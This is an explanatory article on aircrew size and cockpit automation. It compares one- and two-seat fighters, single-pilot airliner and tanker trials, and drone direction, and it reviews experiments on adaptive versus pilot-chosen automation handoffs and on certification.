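| Running the radar | Automatic tracking and merging of sensor data | Doubting an identification |
| Guiding weapons | Missiles and bombs that guide themselves | Judging whether this is the right target |
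| Keeping lookout | Missile warning sensors | Seeing what the sensors miss |
| Communicating | Data links that share positions without speech | Talking to troops while the pilot flies |
| Checking the pilot | Automatic ground collision avoidance | Challenging a bad decision |

The jobs in the right-hand column are easy to leave out of a task list because they have no clear start or finish. An officer who watches the pilot for an hour and finds nothing wrong may appear to have had spare time. Critics of Fitts's list raised a similar objection to dividing work task by task.

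New equipment can also add work. A Navy A-6 pilot surveyed in *A Study of USN Aircrew Attitudes Regarding Technology's Ability* (Britt and Cain, 1993) argued that technology reduces the workload of particular tasks but increases the total workload, because it brings new missions, more options and more complex weapons.

### The single-seat Hornet

The F/A-18 Hornet joined the US Navy's carriers in the early 1980s as a single-seat aircraft for both air combat and ground attack. It served alongside the two-seat F-14, which defended the fleet at long range, and the two-seat A-6, which attacked at night and in bad weather.

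The U.S. Naval Institute's *One Seat Versus Two* (1986) attributes the change to computers and a better cockpit. The pilot could operate the radar and weapons with switches on the throttle and stick, without letting go of either. *Design and Flight Test of One-Man Operability in the F/A-18* adds that engineers could correct many problems by changing software when test flights revealed faults in systems from the displays to the radar.

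A single pilot can also react faster than a two-person crew. In an F-14, the officer in the back interpreted the radar and described the situation to the pilot, while the pilot of a single-seat Hornet saw the radar picture himself. Two aircraft approaching each other at a combined 1,000 knots close by about 1.4 nautical miles during five seconds of conversation. A pair of F-14s also had four people to coordinate, compared with two in a pair of Hornets.

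The article accepted that a single pilot could be overloaded and would keep a poorer lookout. A lone Hornet facing both missile batteries and enemy fighters would almost certainly be lost. But the Navy planned to send Hornets out in twos and fours, so other pilots could share the lookout. This moved some of the second crew member's work to other aircraft rather than to automation.

Single-seat aircraft were also cheaper to crew, because training a second officer cost roughly as much as training a pilot, usually put at $1 million. Britt and Cain found evidence that political and economic factors may decide crew size. The US Marine Corps nevertheless bought the two-seat F/A-18D Hornet for night attack.

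### Three newer pairs

The F-15E, which entered service in the late 1980s, has a second seat for long-range attacks at night. During development, its maker ran the tests described in *Manned Simulation Studies Of Aircrew Workload In The F-15 Dual Role Fighter* (1984), partly to show that crews could fly the missions with a manageable workload. The F-35 has one seat. Its computers merge data from several sensors into one picture, and the pilot's helmet displays flight data and camera images. Stealth also reduces the pilot's workload, because enemy radars struggle to detect the aircraft and the pilot has fewer missiles to evade. The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of automation alone, because the F-35 mainly replaces other types and the F-15E carries heavier loads.

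**F/A-18E and F/A-18F.** The US Navy flies both the single-seat E and the two-seat F versions of the Super Hornet, which is larger than the original Hornet. They have essentially the same radar, engines and weapons, but the F carries less fuel. Automation made a single seat possible in much the same way as in the original Hornet. The second seat is useful on missions that involve a lot of talking and map work, such as directing other aircraft's attacks near friendly troops. Automation and better displays also cut the crew of the Navy's electronic attack aircraft from four in the EA-6B to two in its successor, the EA-18G, which derives from the F.

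Dassault Aviation's *Rafale* (2023) describes two single-seat versions, the air force's C and the navy's M, and a two-seat version, the air force's B. All three share a mission system that merges sensor data and can follow the terrain automatically at low altitude. The French air force uses the B for nuclear strike, which requires a long, low flight through defended airspace. The French navy, which dropped its planned two-seat version to save money, gives the same kind of mission to the single-seat M. The two services chose different crew sizes for nearly the same aircraft and mission, so the tasks alone can't have determined the choice.

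### What direct comparisons found

Few studies have compared one and two crew members in the same combat aircraft. Britt and Cain summarise two from the 1980s. In one, from 1985, the Center for Naval Analyses had Navy crews fly a simulated Hornet with one or two seats. Two-seat crews did better across five missions on a combined score for survival and success, though the difference fell just short of significance at the usual 5% level (p ≈ 0.07). They were not significantly better at night attack, and single pilots did slightly better at attacking in bad weather. Both results are surprising because night and bad weather are the usual arguments for a second seat.

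In 1987 the aircraft maker General Dynamics studied the F-16 as a reconnaissance aircraft and recommended two seats for night missions against strong defences. It also suggested a design improvement that could make one seat enough. Britt and Cain think this study and the Navy's may disagree about night missions because the Navy's scenario made threats easier to avoid.

*Integrated Mission Precision Attack Cockpit Technology (IMPACT)*, a later Air Force study by Montecalvo, Rolek and colleagues (1994), gives more detail on workload. Four fighter pilots flew a ten-minute night attack in an F-15E simulator. A command aircraft redirected the pilot to a Scud missile launcher on a bridge. He had to enter the new route, evade a missile, make a radar map, find and bomb the launcher, and shoot down an enemy aircraft on the way out.

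Each pilot flew the mission first with an experimenter acting as the weapon systems officer, and then as if the F-15E had only one seat. Afterwards he read a description of a similar mission in a hypothetical single-seat fighter of 2005 and estimated what his workload would be on that mission.

| Part of the mission | F-15E alone, compared with a crew of two | Imaginary fighter, compared with the two-seat F-15E |
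|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | Higher, but not significantly | Significantly lower |
| Changing the route | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Finding the target | Significantly higher workload | No significant difference |
| Using weapons | Significantly higher workload | No significant difference |

The extra work came mainly where the second person would have been using the sensors and weapons. With only four pilots, the study could easily have missed a real difference in overall workload. The figures for the imaginary fighter are even weaker evidence, because nobody flew it. Psychological stress while evading the missile was close to the maximum in all three cockpits, so better displays may do little to reduce it.

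The pilots also rated seven technologies for the future cockpit. They expected the most from sensor fusion, data links, sensors that follow the pilot's head, and helmet displays, and the least from software like the Pilot's Associate. The F-35 later had versions of the top four.

These studies are more than 30 years old, used simulators, and provide little evidence about the errors a second person catches, so they are not a good modern comparison. The Super Hornet would suit a new one because the Navy already has trained crews for both the single-seat and two-seat versions, but no public results from such a test appear to exist.

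### Opinions and accident records

Britt and Cain surveyed 290 Navy pilots and flight officers from four types of aircraft. Hornet pilots thought a second crew member would reduce success on most missions and make no difference at night or against strong defences. Crews of the F-14, A-6 and EA-6B rated two seats better for all six missions in the survey.

Both groups had reasons to favour the cockpit they knew. Most Hornet pilots had never flown operationally with a second crew member, and flight officers were judging the need for their own jobs. But F-14 crews thought that a second person contributed more to night attacks and strikes against strong defences than to air combat, their main mission. That answer is more convincing because it did not serve their interests. Starr and Welch (1991) had already surveyed 404 Air Force pilots for *A Study of Pilot Attitudes Regarding the Impact on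 Mission Effectiveness* and found that the pilots' views of the second crew member also depended on the aircraft they flew.

Britt and Cain cite 34 accidents in the Air Force's Red Flag combat exercises, more than two-thirds of which involved flying a working aircraft into the ground. They thought another crew member might have prevented many accidents of this kind. Automatic ground collision avoidance now prevents some of them, which weakens this argument for a second seat, but the system can't warn a pilot who is attacking the wrong target.

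Comparing accident rates is harder. Shappell and Wiegmann, in *U.S. Naval Aviation Mishaps, 1977-92*, found that accidents attributed to human error in single-piloted and dual-piloted naval aircraft differed in phase of flight and time of day. But an F-14 has two crew members and only one pilot, so counting pilots may group it with the single-seat Hornet. Dual-piloted aircraft also tend to be larger and fly less demanding missions.

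A 1980 Boeing study of airliners had a similar problem. It found that airliners with two crew members in the cockpit had a better safety record than those with three, but the aircraft also differed in design, so the result doesn't show that the third person made flying less safe. Boeing also had an interest in the result, because it was developing two new airliners at the time.

### Does directing drones need a second seat?

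China's J-20S, a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, first appeared in photographs in 2021. Chinese state media have described directing drones as one of its roles. The second officer could also run electronic warfare or plan attacks for other aircraft. China has published no tests showing which of these jobs justified the second seat.

The US Air Force plans to have pilots of single-seat fighters command its new uncrewed aircraft. In 2023 it based its planning on two drones for each of several hundred fighters. In an October 2025 demonstration over Nevada, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct an MQ-20 drone. The flight showed that a single pilot could send the commands, but not that he could do so in combat.

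The number of drones one person can direct depends on how often each needs attention, for how long, and how much attention the person can spare:

number of drones = share of attention available × time between instructions / time per instruction

In this example with invented numbers, each instruction takes ten seconds, a pilot flying alone can spare 30% of his attention, and an officer in the back seat can spare 80%.

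| Each drone needs an instruction | Pilot alone | Back-seat officer |
|---|---|---|
| Every minute | 1 | 4 |
| Every five minutes | 9 | 24 |

On these assumptions, a more independent drone helps the pilot more than a second crew member does. But the formula treats the work as evenly spread over time. If missiles threaten the fighter and all its drones at once, all the aircraft need attention in the same few seconds, when the pilot has the least to spare.

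*AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment* (Durbin and Hicks, 2009) describes an Army experiment in which ten Apache pilots, in crews of two, shared the work of flying simulated escort missions while using one drone. On a ten-point workload scale, the gunners rated the missions at 2.6 and the pilots at 2.9, well below the Army's limit of 6. Expert observers gave higher ratings, 4.9 for the gunners and 4.3 for the pilots. They could see the whole battle, so they may have noticed mistakes that the crews missed.

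The gunners spent 49% of their time looking at the drone's video screen and 6% looking outside. They occasionally neglected other tasks, for example by not answering radio calls or by letting the helicopter's own sight drift. The pilots looked outside about 75% of the time. The gunners' time looking inside and the pilots' time looking outside added up to more than 150% of one person's time.

The drone probably wasn't the main reason the gunners looked inside so much. In the one mission flown without it, the gunner looked outside only 2% of the time because he was using the helicopter's own sensors. Gunners also said the drone's view from above made targets easier to find, which offset some of the work of managing it. The results support keeping two people in a low-flying attack helicopter, but they may apply less to a fighter at high altitude, where the pilot doesn't have to watch for trees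 and wires.

More recent research has not settled how many drones one pilot can direct before performance declines. The Munich experiment of 2025, which tested up to seven drones per pilot, was too small to establish that limit. No public study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared one-seat and two-seat fighter crews directing the same drones against a capable enemy. Until one does, the J-20S and the American plans indicate what each air force expects but are weaker evidence of which is right.

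### One pilot in an airliner or a tanker

Airlines have more modest proposals for reducing crews. In "extended minimum-crew operations", two pilots would handle takeoff and landing, but one could rest during the cruise while the other flew alone. "Single-pilot operations" would have only one pilot for the whole flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on both.

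EASA's research concluded that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025). This does not establish how much more dangerous a flight with one pilot would be. EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends going further. Its *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* also considers the economic, social and environmental effects of cruising with one pilot. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) examine the risks of having a single pilot throughout the flight in *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs*.

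IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, lists the main risks of a lone pilot in the cruise as workload, uncorrected errors, incapacitation, fatigue and security. The federation has an interest in keeping two pilots, but it says that EASA's own assessment identified the same risks. Several have little to do with how many tasks the pilot must perform. A lone pilot with almost nothing to do can still fall ill, fall asleep or misread a clearance with nobody to notice. A resting colleague could take over, but would first have to wake up and work out what was happening.

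Comparisons of flying with and without a second pilot are scarce for fighters, but civil researchers have run some. Hong, Tian and colleagues (2024) measured the workload of 46 pilots who flew low-visibility approaches in a Boeing 737 simulator under both conditions, and examined how it depended on their professional ability. Faulhaber, in *From Crewed to Single-Pilot Operations*, had 14 pilots fly short approaches and landings in an Airbus A320 simulator. Approaches are a sensible test of high workload, but not of how well a lone pilot stays alert through hours of cruise.

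In October 2022, the US Air Force tested a smaller crew on two flights of its KC-46 aerial refuelling tanker from McConnell Air Force Base in Kansas. The KC-46 normally has two pilots and a boom operator, who controls the refuelling pipe. After practising in simulators, the crew flew with one pilot and no copilot. The boom operator sat in the cockpit when not refuelling, and a second instructor pilot was on board as a safety observer. The first flight stayed near the airfield, and the second was a full refuelling mission.

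The Air Force wanted to be able to launch tankers quickly in a war, when waiting for a full crew might mean losing the aircraft on the ground. Under EASA's standard, an airline must show that one pilot is as safe as two, but a commander may accept a riskier flight if the alternative is worse.

The flights showed that one pilot could complete a planned mission in a tanker with modern automation, but the Air Force has not published workload scores, error counts or a comparison with a normal crew. The safety observer also removed the most serious risk of flying with one pilot. If the pilot collapsed on a wartime flight without an observer, the boom operator would have to land a large jet without being trained as a pilot.

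## Whether the designer, the pilot or the machine should decide

A good copilot notices when the pilot has too much to do and takes over the radio. When the pilot is alone or both pilots are busy, the designer, the pilot or the software must decide whether to move a task to the automation. The designer can decide before the aircraft flies, while the pilot or the software can decide in flight.

### The case for each

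A fixed division of work is easy to learn because the pilot always knows who is doing what and instructors can teach one set of habits. Engineers can also test one arrangement thoroughly. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, report Air Force experiments that support consistency, though the participants were people supervising simulated drones, not aircrew. They assigned imaging tasks to the drones and then rerouted the drones. They finished faster when both tasks had a similar level of automation than when one was highly automated and the other mostly manual. A busier follow-up experiment gave the same result and further evidence of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about how the automation is set.

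The usual objection to static automation is that a division of tasks that suits cruise flight may not suit an attack. Defenders can reply that the designer should plan for the hardest moment and leave the automation on. That works for engine control, where the computer is better throughout the flight, but less well for tasks that need the pilot's judgement whenever there is time for it.

Letting the pilot choose preserves the pilot's authority and uses what only the pilot knows, such as a plan agreed over the radio a minute ago. However, choosing adds to the pilot's workload, as the students with a button for automating tracking found, and the need to choose tends to arise when the pilot is busiest. Pilots can avoid some of this by setting the automation before a busy period, but only if they expect one.

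Letting the machine allocate tasks spares the pilot the extra decision but raises three other objections. The first is that a change in allocation can surprise the pilot. Miller and Dorneich count Microsoft's "infamous" Office Assistant, the animated paper clip that offered unrequested help, as the most widely deployed associate system so far. Office users could ignore the paper clip, but a pilot can't ignore a change in who is flying. Designers can have the system announce each change, but this gives the pilot another message to read.

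Software can also choose the wrong task to automate. In *What to Automate*, Taylor (2013) examined this with students who drove a simulated ground robot while watching for threats and for changes on a map. Adaptive automation beat static automation when it relieved the mental demand that was too high. When it relieved a different one, it helped much less and sometimes raised workload. A single workload score is therefore not enough to trigger automation, because it doesn't identify which demand is too high.

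The third objection is that a change of control takes the pilot's attention just when the pilot has least to spare. Control could instead change early, or only after the new situation has clearly settled, but these remedies conflict.

The boundary between the first two options is not sharp. Taylor calls an ordinary autopilot adaptable because the pilot can adjust it at any time, while Vogl and colleagues call it static in their Army review. The practical difference is how many useful choices the pilot gets and how much work each one takes.

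### Calling a play

Christopher Miller, who had helped build the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, and Raja Parasuraman, who had worked on the Navy's experiments, tried to make choosing less work for the pilot. In 2007 they proposed delegation interfaces, in which a person instructs automation much as a supervisor instructs a capable subordinate. One version borrows from team sports, where a quarterback calls a play by name and the other players know their parts.

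In a cockpit, it could work like this:

1. Before the flight, the crew and the designers agree on a set of plays. Each has a goal, the steps that can achieve it and the permitted alternatives.
2. The pilot calls a play, for example "defend" when a missile warning sounds.
3. If there is time, the pilot adds limits, such as "no turn" because a wingman is close.
4. The software fills in whatever the pilot left open, here the jamming and the type and timing of the decoys.
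5. If it can't carry out the play within those limits, it reports this. Otherwise it starts, and the pilot can change or cancel the play.

The pilot can give a one-word command or a detailed order, depending on the time available. Because the pilot has named the play, the software doesn't need to infer what the pilot intends.

Delegation is still adaptable automation, so it depends on a pilot who notices the problem and can speak or press a button. It also depends on having a suitable play, and an unexpected event may not fit any of those available. A pilot who has relied on plays may then be slow to build a response step by step.

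Shaw and colleagues tested a simple form of delegation with people controlling simulated drones. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, summarises the results. Participants tracked more targets when they could choose among manual control, partial automation and full automation than when they had fewer options. They took about as long in every condition to deal with an event that the automation could not handle. They typically took manual control of the affected part and increased the automation of everything else, a sensible strategy that static automation would not have allowed. But the experiment had no static condition, so the gain may have come from having more automation rather than from being able to choose it.

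### Head-to-head experiments

O'Hara and Higgins describe several experiments that compared the alternatives directly. In all six in the table, the participants, mostly students, supervised vehicles or moved a robot arm. None of the six tested aircrew flying an aircraft.

| Task | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and ground robots, 2009 (students) | Manual, static, adaptive | Adaptive was best for noticing changes and had the lowest workload; awareness was no better than with static |
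| Ground robots, 2010 (students) | Manual, static, adaptive | Mixed for detecting threats; no effect on workload |
| Drones, 2011 | Static, adaptive | Adaptive gave better image analysis and lower workload |
| Several uncrewed vehicles, 2011 (students) | Manual, static, adaptive | No difference in detecting targets; adaptive improved awareness, workload and trust |
| Several autonomous vehicles, 2012 (students) | Adaptable, adaptive | Adaptable gave better performance and more confidence, but higher workload |
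| Robot arm, 2013 (students) | Static, adaptable, adaptive, and a combination | The combination generally gave the best performance and the lowest workload |

In the 2009 experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, static automation identified targets for the student all the time. The adaptive version did so only after the student's detection of changes on the map fell below a set level. Students did better with the adaptive version even though it helped them less, a surprising result and the kind of evidence that supporters of adaptive automation need.

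A later experiment casts doubt on the explanation. Gloria Calhoun's team at the Air Force Research Laboratory had found the advantage shown in the third row of the table, and found it again in 2012. In *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues (2013) then tested whether people benefited from well-timed help or simply from a change that renewed their attention. They changed the level of automation according to performance in one group and according to elapsed time in the other. Performance did not differ significantly between the groups. The groups also had different numbers of changes, so the researchers recommended a follow-up with yoked schedules, as in Prinzel's EEG experiment. Until someone runs it, any variation in the work, including a scheduled return to manual control, remains a possible explanation for part of the advantage.

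Results are more consistent when studies compare changes chosen by the pilot with changes chosen by the machine. In the 2012 experiment, Kidwell and colleagues thought that choosing the changes themselves kept people involved, which would explain both the better performance and the extra work. The students with the robot arm preferred their own commands to changes triggered by their performance, because they felt more in control and the automatic changes sometimes confused them. They did best, however, with a system that offered both and let them overrule the automatic changes. Johnson cites experiments by Sauer and colleagues that found no clear advantage for any mode on the main task. Under high stress, people with adaptable automation worked more actively and felt more confident, while help triggered by poor performance sometimes increased fatigue and anxiety.

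In Johnson's meta-analysis, the average benefit of adaptive automation over static or manual control was about 0.35 standard deviations for task performance (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.60) and 0.50 for workload (0.25 to 0.75). Triggers based on the person's state had the largest effects and those based on performance the smallest. These averages don't show who should decide, because Johnson also counted user-started changes as adaptive.

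### The cost of switching

Changing the division of work can itself hurt performance. In an experiment by Di Nocera and colleagues, students played Tetris with or without an aid that showed where the falling block would land. Gaining the aid and losing it both disrupted the mental work of rotating the blocks. At the hardest level, students still did better when they gained the aid than when they lost it, but at the easiest level they did better when they lost it. The switches followed a schedule, so better timing might have reduced the harm.

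Reinerman-Jones and colleagues studied students supervising ground robots and found that more automation helped at every level of demand. But the switching in the adaptive condition harmed performance when demand was high, which is when adaptive automation is supposed to be useful.

A rough formula shows how long help must last to repay the attention that it costs:

shortest useful period = attention lost in two switches / share of attention saved

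If each switch takes three seconds of the pilot's attention and the automation frees 20% of that attention while it is on, it must stay on for 6 / 0.2 = 30 seconds to make up for switching it on and off. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a loop that switches every 14 seconds, as NASA's did on average, could leave a pilot worse off. Taylor recommends a short delay before each change so that the system doesn't respond to a brief peak. A missile attack may be over before such a delay and the 30 seconds have passed. For threats that short, it is better to decide how to divide the work before entering defended airspace.

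### The Army's experiment with 24 aviators

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) studied the handoff itself in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory ran the experiment in 2025 with 24 rated Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flying hours. The aviators did all four tasks, including the radio calls, on the laboratory's version of the MATB, which has warning lights in place of gauges.

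The researchers considered live physiological signals too noisy to control the automation, so they used a workload model called IMPRINT. Like the Munich helicopter associate's estimate, it accounts for conflicts between simultaneous tasks. They calculated a workload score in advance for all 192 possible combinations of task states. During a session, the software looked up the score for the current combination, tracked workload over the last ten seconds and projected it five seconds ahead.

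When workload exceeded an upper limit, the controller picked the task whose automation would reduce workload most. In an invented example, the limit is 30 and a pilot who is tracking, managing fuel and answering a radio call has a score of 36, so the controller would pick whichever of the three tasks would lower the score most if automated.

| Task given to the automation | Predicted workload |
|---|---|
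| Tracking | 27 |
| Fuel | 29 |
| Radio | 22 |

The controller would take over the radio. When workload fell below a lower limit, it picked a task to give back to the pilot. This rule is based on how demanding a task is, not how important it is. A real pilot might want to keep the radio during an attack, because the next call could be an order to stop.

Each pilot did four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of two handoff types and two displays, in varying order. With voluntary handoffs, a switch on the screen turned red to suggest automating a task or green to suggest taking it back, and the pilot decided. With forced handoffs, the system made the change and the pilot could neither refuse nor reverse it. One display had only the switches, while the other added a panel with the estimated workload, the limits and some settings for the automation's decisions. The automation was deliberately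 imperfect, scoring about 80% on most tasks, roughly as well as a novice or slightly better.

The table gives the average results. Higher is better for the scores.

| Measure | Sparser, forced | Sparser, voluntary | Fuller, forced | Fuller, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
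| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Awareness: perceiving | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Awareness: understanding | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Awareness: projecting | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Looking at the fuel task while it was automated (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

Vogl and colleagues combined ten measures of workload and found a significant effect of the display (p = .002), no significant effect of the handoff (p = .205) and a significant interaction between the two (p = .006). They conclude that the fuller display increased workload and made multitasking and monitoring worse, but their own averages contradict this. The display had a significant effect on only two individual measures, multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score, and pilots did better on both with the fuller display. The pilots' own workload ratings hardly differed. The researchers reversed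 the sign of several scores so that higher numbers would always mean more workload, and a mistake in that step could explain the conflict.

The awareness results have a similar problem. Participants answered questions about the task while the software froze it. Vogl and colleagues write that the sparser display improved both understanding and projection. The averages support this for understanding, but projection was much better with the fuller display. The gain was largest with forced handoffs, from 0.21 to 0.72, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 with voluntary ones. If these figures are right, an explanation is most useful when the machine acts without the pilot's approval, which is nearly the opposite of the published advice to use sparse displays by default.

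Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it showed them more of its reasoning. Letting people choose how much to see did not improve accuracy over a fixed setting, which is another reason for caution about the Army team's suggestion of explanations on demand.

The evidence for voluntary handoffs is stronger. Pilots understood the situation better with voluntary handoffs under both displays (p < .001), and their radio scores were much higher. Forced handoffs reduced understanding by 0.15 with the sparser display and by 0.25 with the fuller one. However, one of the questions about understanding was which tasks had recently been automated, and people easily remember a switch they pressed themselves. Pilots were also slightly worse at perceiving the current state of the tasks with voluntary handoffs (p = .020),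 a drawback that the recommendations omit.

The handoff had a significant overall effect on trust (p = .002), but the display did not (p = .098). The trust questionnaire showed no significant difference. The result depends mainly on where pilots looked, especially how much they watched the fuel task while it was automated. Vogl and colleagues interpret less watching as more trust. But pilots should watch automation that scores 80%, and in the Navy's experiments people who stopped watching missed most of the automation's failures.

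The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small, the sessions short and the simulation simple, with no motion or danger. They also tested only the two extremes of each feature. The model could look five seconds ahead because the software had the script of the session, and no such script exists in combat. Every condition was adaptive, so the experiment can't show whether any of them would beat a good fixed division of work.

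### When the pilot doesn't answer

Vogl and colleagues recommend "autonomy-by-consent", with voluntary handoffs as the default. The evidence on pilots' understanding supports them when the pilot is awake and has a moment to spare. But an unconscious pilot can't consent, and a pilot fighting to control a damaged aircraft may not see a small switch turn red. Vogl and colleagues accept forced takeovers in emergencies such as an imminent collision or loss of control, provided that the system explains itself and the pilot can quickly take the task back. Their experiment did not test that arrangement, because pilots could not take the task back after a forced handoff.

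The difficult cases are between the routine and the emergency. Consider a prompt that the pilot doesn't answer. Under a consent rule nothing happens, and under a veto rule the machine acts. If *p* is the probability that the pilot really needs the help, acting is the better default when:

*p* × cost of missing help > (1 − *p*) × cost of unwanted help

How often pilots answer affects how much the choice of default matters, but not which default is better. For the brain-signal trigger described earlier, *p* is about 0.28, so the machine should act when the pilot doesn't answer only if failing to give needed help does at least 2.6 times as much harm as giving unwanted help. Releasing flares easily meets this condition, but taking the controls in close formation may not.

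A pilot who has answered every prompt for an hour and then stops is more likely to be in trouble, so his silence also raises *p*. But he may be ignoring the prompt on purpose, and software that treats every unanswered prompt as a sign of incapacity will sometimes take a task from a pilot who is concentrating.

### Designs between consent and takeover

A designer can use more than one rule in the same cockpit. The rules differ mainly in what happens when the pilot does not respond.

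| Rule | If the pilot is silent | A task it could suit |
|---|---|---|
| Consent each time | Nothing changes | Abandoning an attack |
| Consent before flight | The machine follows the agreed rule | Making flares automatic in defended airspace |
| Action unless vetoed | The task moves when time runs out | Taking over fuel transfers |
| Forced action | The task moves at once | Pulling up before hitting the ground |

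Pilots can consent before a flight to what the machine may do, as in Britain's Cognitive Cockpit, but this works only for circumstances they have foreseen. Letting the machine act unless the pilot vetoes it works better when the pilot is busy, but the time limit has to suit the task. In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues on managing faults in a life-support system, students had 45 seconds to stop the computer's repair. A missile may leave a pilot three or four seconds, barely enough to read the message, so the machine would in effect take over without consent.

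People can dislike forced action even when it works well. Itoh and Inagaki had skilled drivers try three kinds of collision protection in a simulator: a warning, a stiffer steering wheel, and a system that overrode the driver and steered to safety. The override prevented collisions most effectively. Drivers found all three acceptable but liked the override least. Pilots came to accept automatic ground collision avoidance, which serves one narrow purpose and doesn't intervene until almost the last moment. Each forced takeover that designers add will have to meet a similar standard, and will give the pilot another exception to remember.

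Delegation can be combined with these rules. A pilot could call plays when there is time, and the contract agreed before flight could name the play that starts if the pilot doesn't respond. This would limit the machine's independent actions to a short list the pilot has rehearsed. No experiment appears to have tested the combination with aircrew.

### Certifying automation that changes its role

An authority has to accept that an aircraft is safe before it enters service. Civil rules for large aeroplanes in the United States and Europe require the equipment crews use to behave predictably and unambiguously, and to let the crew intervene. They also require designers to show that any failure that could destroy the aircraft is extremely improbable. Military authorities certify their own aircraft and can accept more risk, but they need similar evidence. No airworthiness rule appears to deal specifically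 with automation that changes its own share of the work, so such a system has to meet the general rules.

Predictability is the hardest requirement to meet. A static system has one division of work to test. The Army's simulation had four tasks that could each be manual or automated, which gives 2⁴ = 16 divisions and 64 ways to move from one to another by switching a single task. With ten tasks and six levels of authority for each, there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, divisions, which is too many to test in flight or to teach pilots what to expect in each case.

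Human-factors guidance suggests ways to keep the problem manageable. It isn't airworthiness law, but it indicates what a reviewer is likely to ask. O'Hara and Higgins list the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines for adaptive automation in control rooms:

- Define the possible roles of people and machines in advance, and keep them few.
- Give operators controls for changing the automation.
- Warn them of an automatic change early enough for them to override it.
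- Identify what triggered the change.
- Confirm that the change has happened.

The third guideline would rule out a takeover in the last second before a crash, unless the designers could justify an exception. Guidance for aviation is thinner. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human-factors standard, designers should make automation give the most help when workload is highest and never start that help unexpectedly. Those instructions are hard to follow together, because an overloaded pilot is the most likely to miss a warning that help is starting. The US military's 2012 design standard requires only that a system have some way to change the roles of people and machines. O'Hara and Higgins found no guidance on how many arrangements an operator can manage, where to set the thresholds or how long each arrangement should last.

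Cahill and Callari propose building a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe, from the start of design. It would have to show that pilots know who is responsible for each task, that changes don't surprise them and that they can recover from errors. Early tests would use simple prototypes, and the final tests would use realistic missions in a high-fidelity simulator. This suits adaptive automation better than a single test at the end, because a confusing handoff is much easier to fix before the software is finished.

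The choice of trigger largely determines how hard it is to show that an adaptive system is safe. A rule such as "make the flares automatic on entering defended airspace" always gives the same result for the same input, so engineers can test it and pilots can learn it. A trigger based on brain signals is less consistent, so its designers would have to show that it is safe across the whole range of people and conditions, including high G-forces and fatigue. The first adaptive systems approved for more than a single emergency task will therefore probably respond to events outside the pilot's body.
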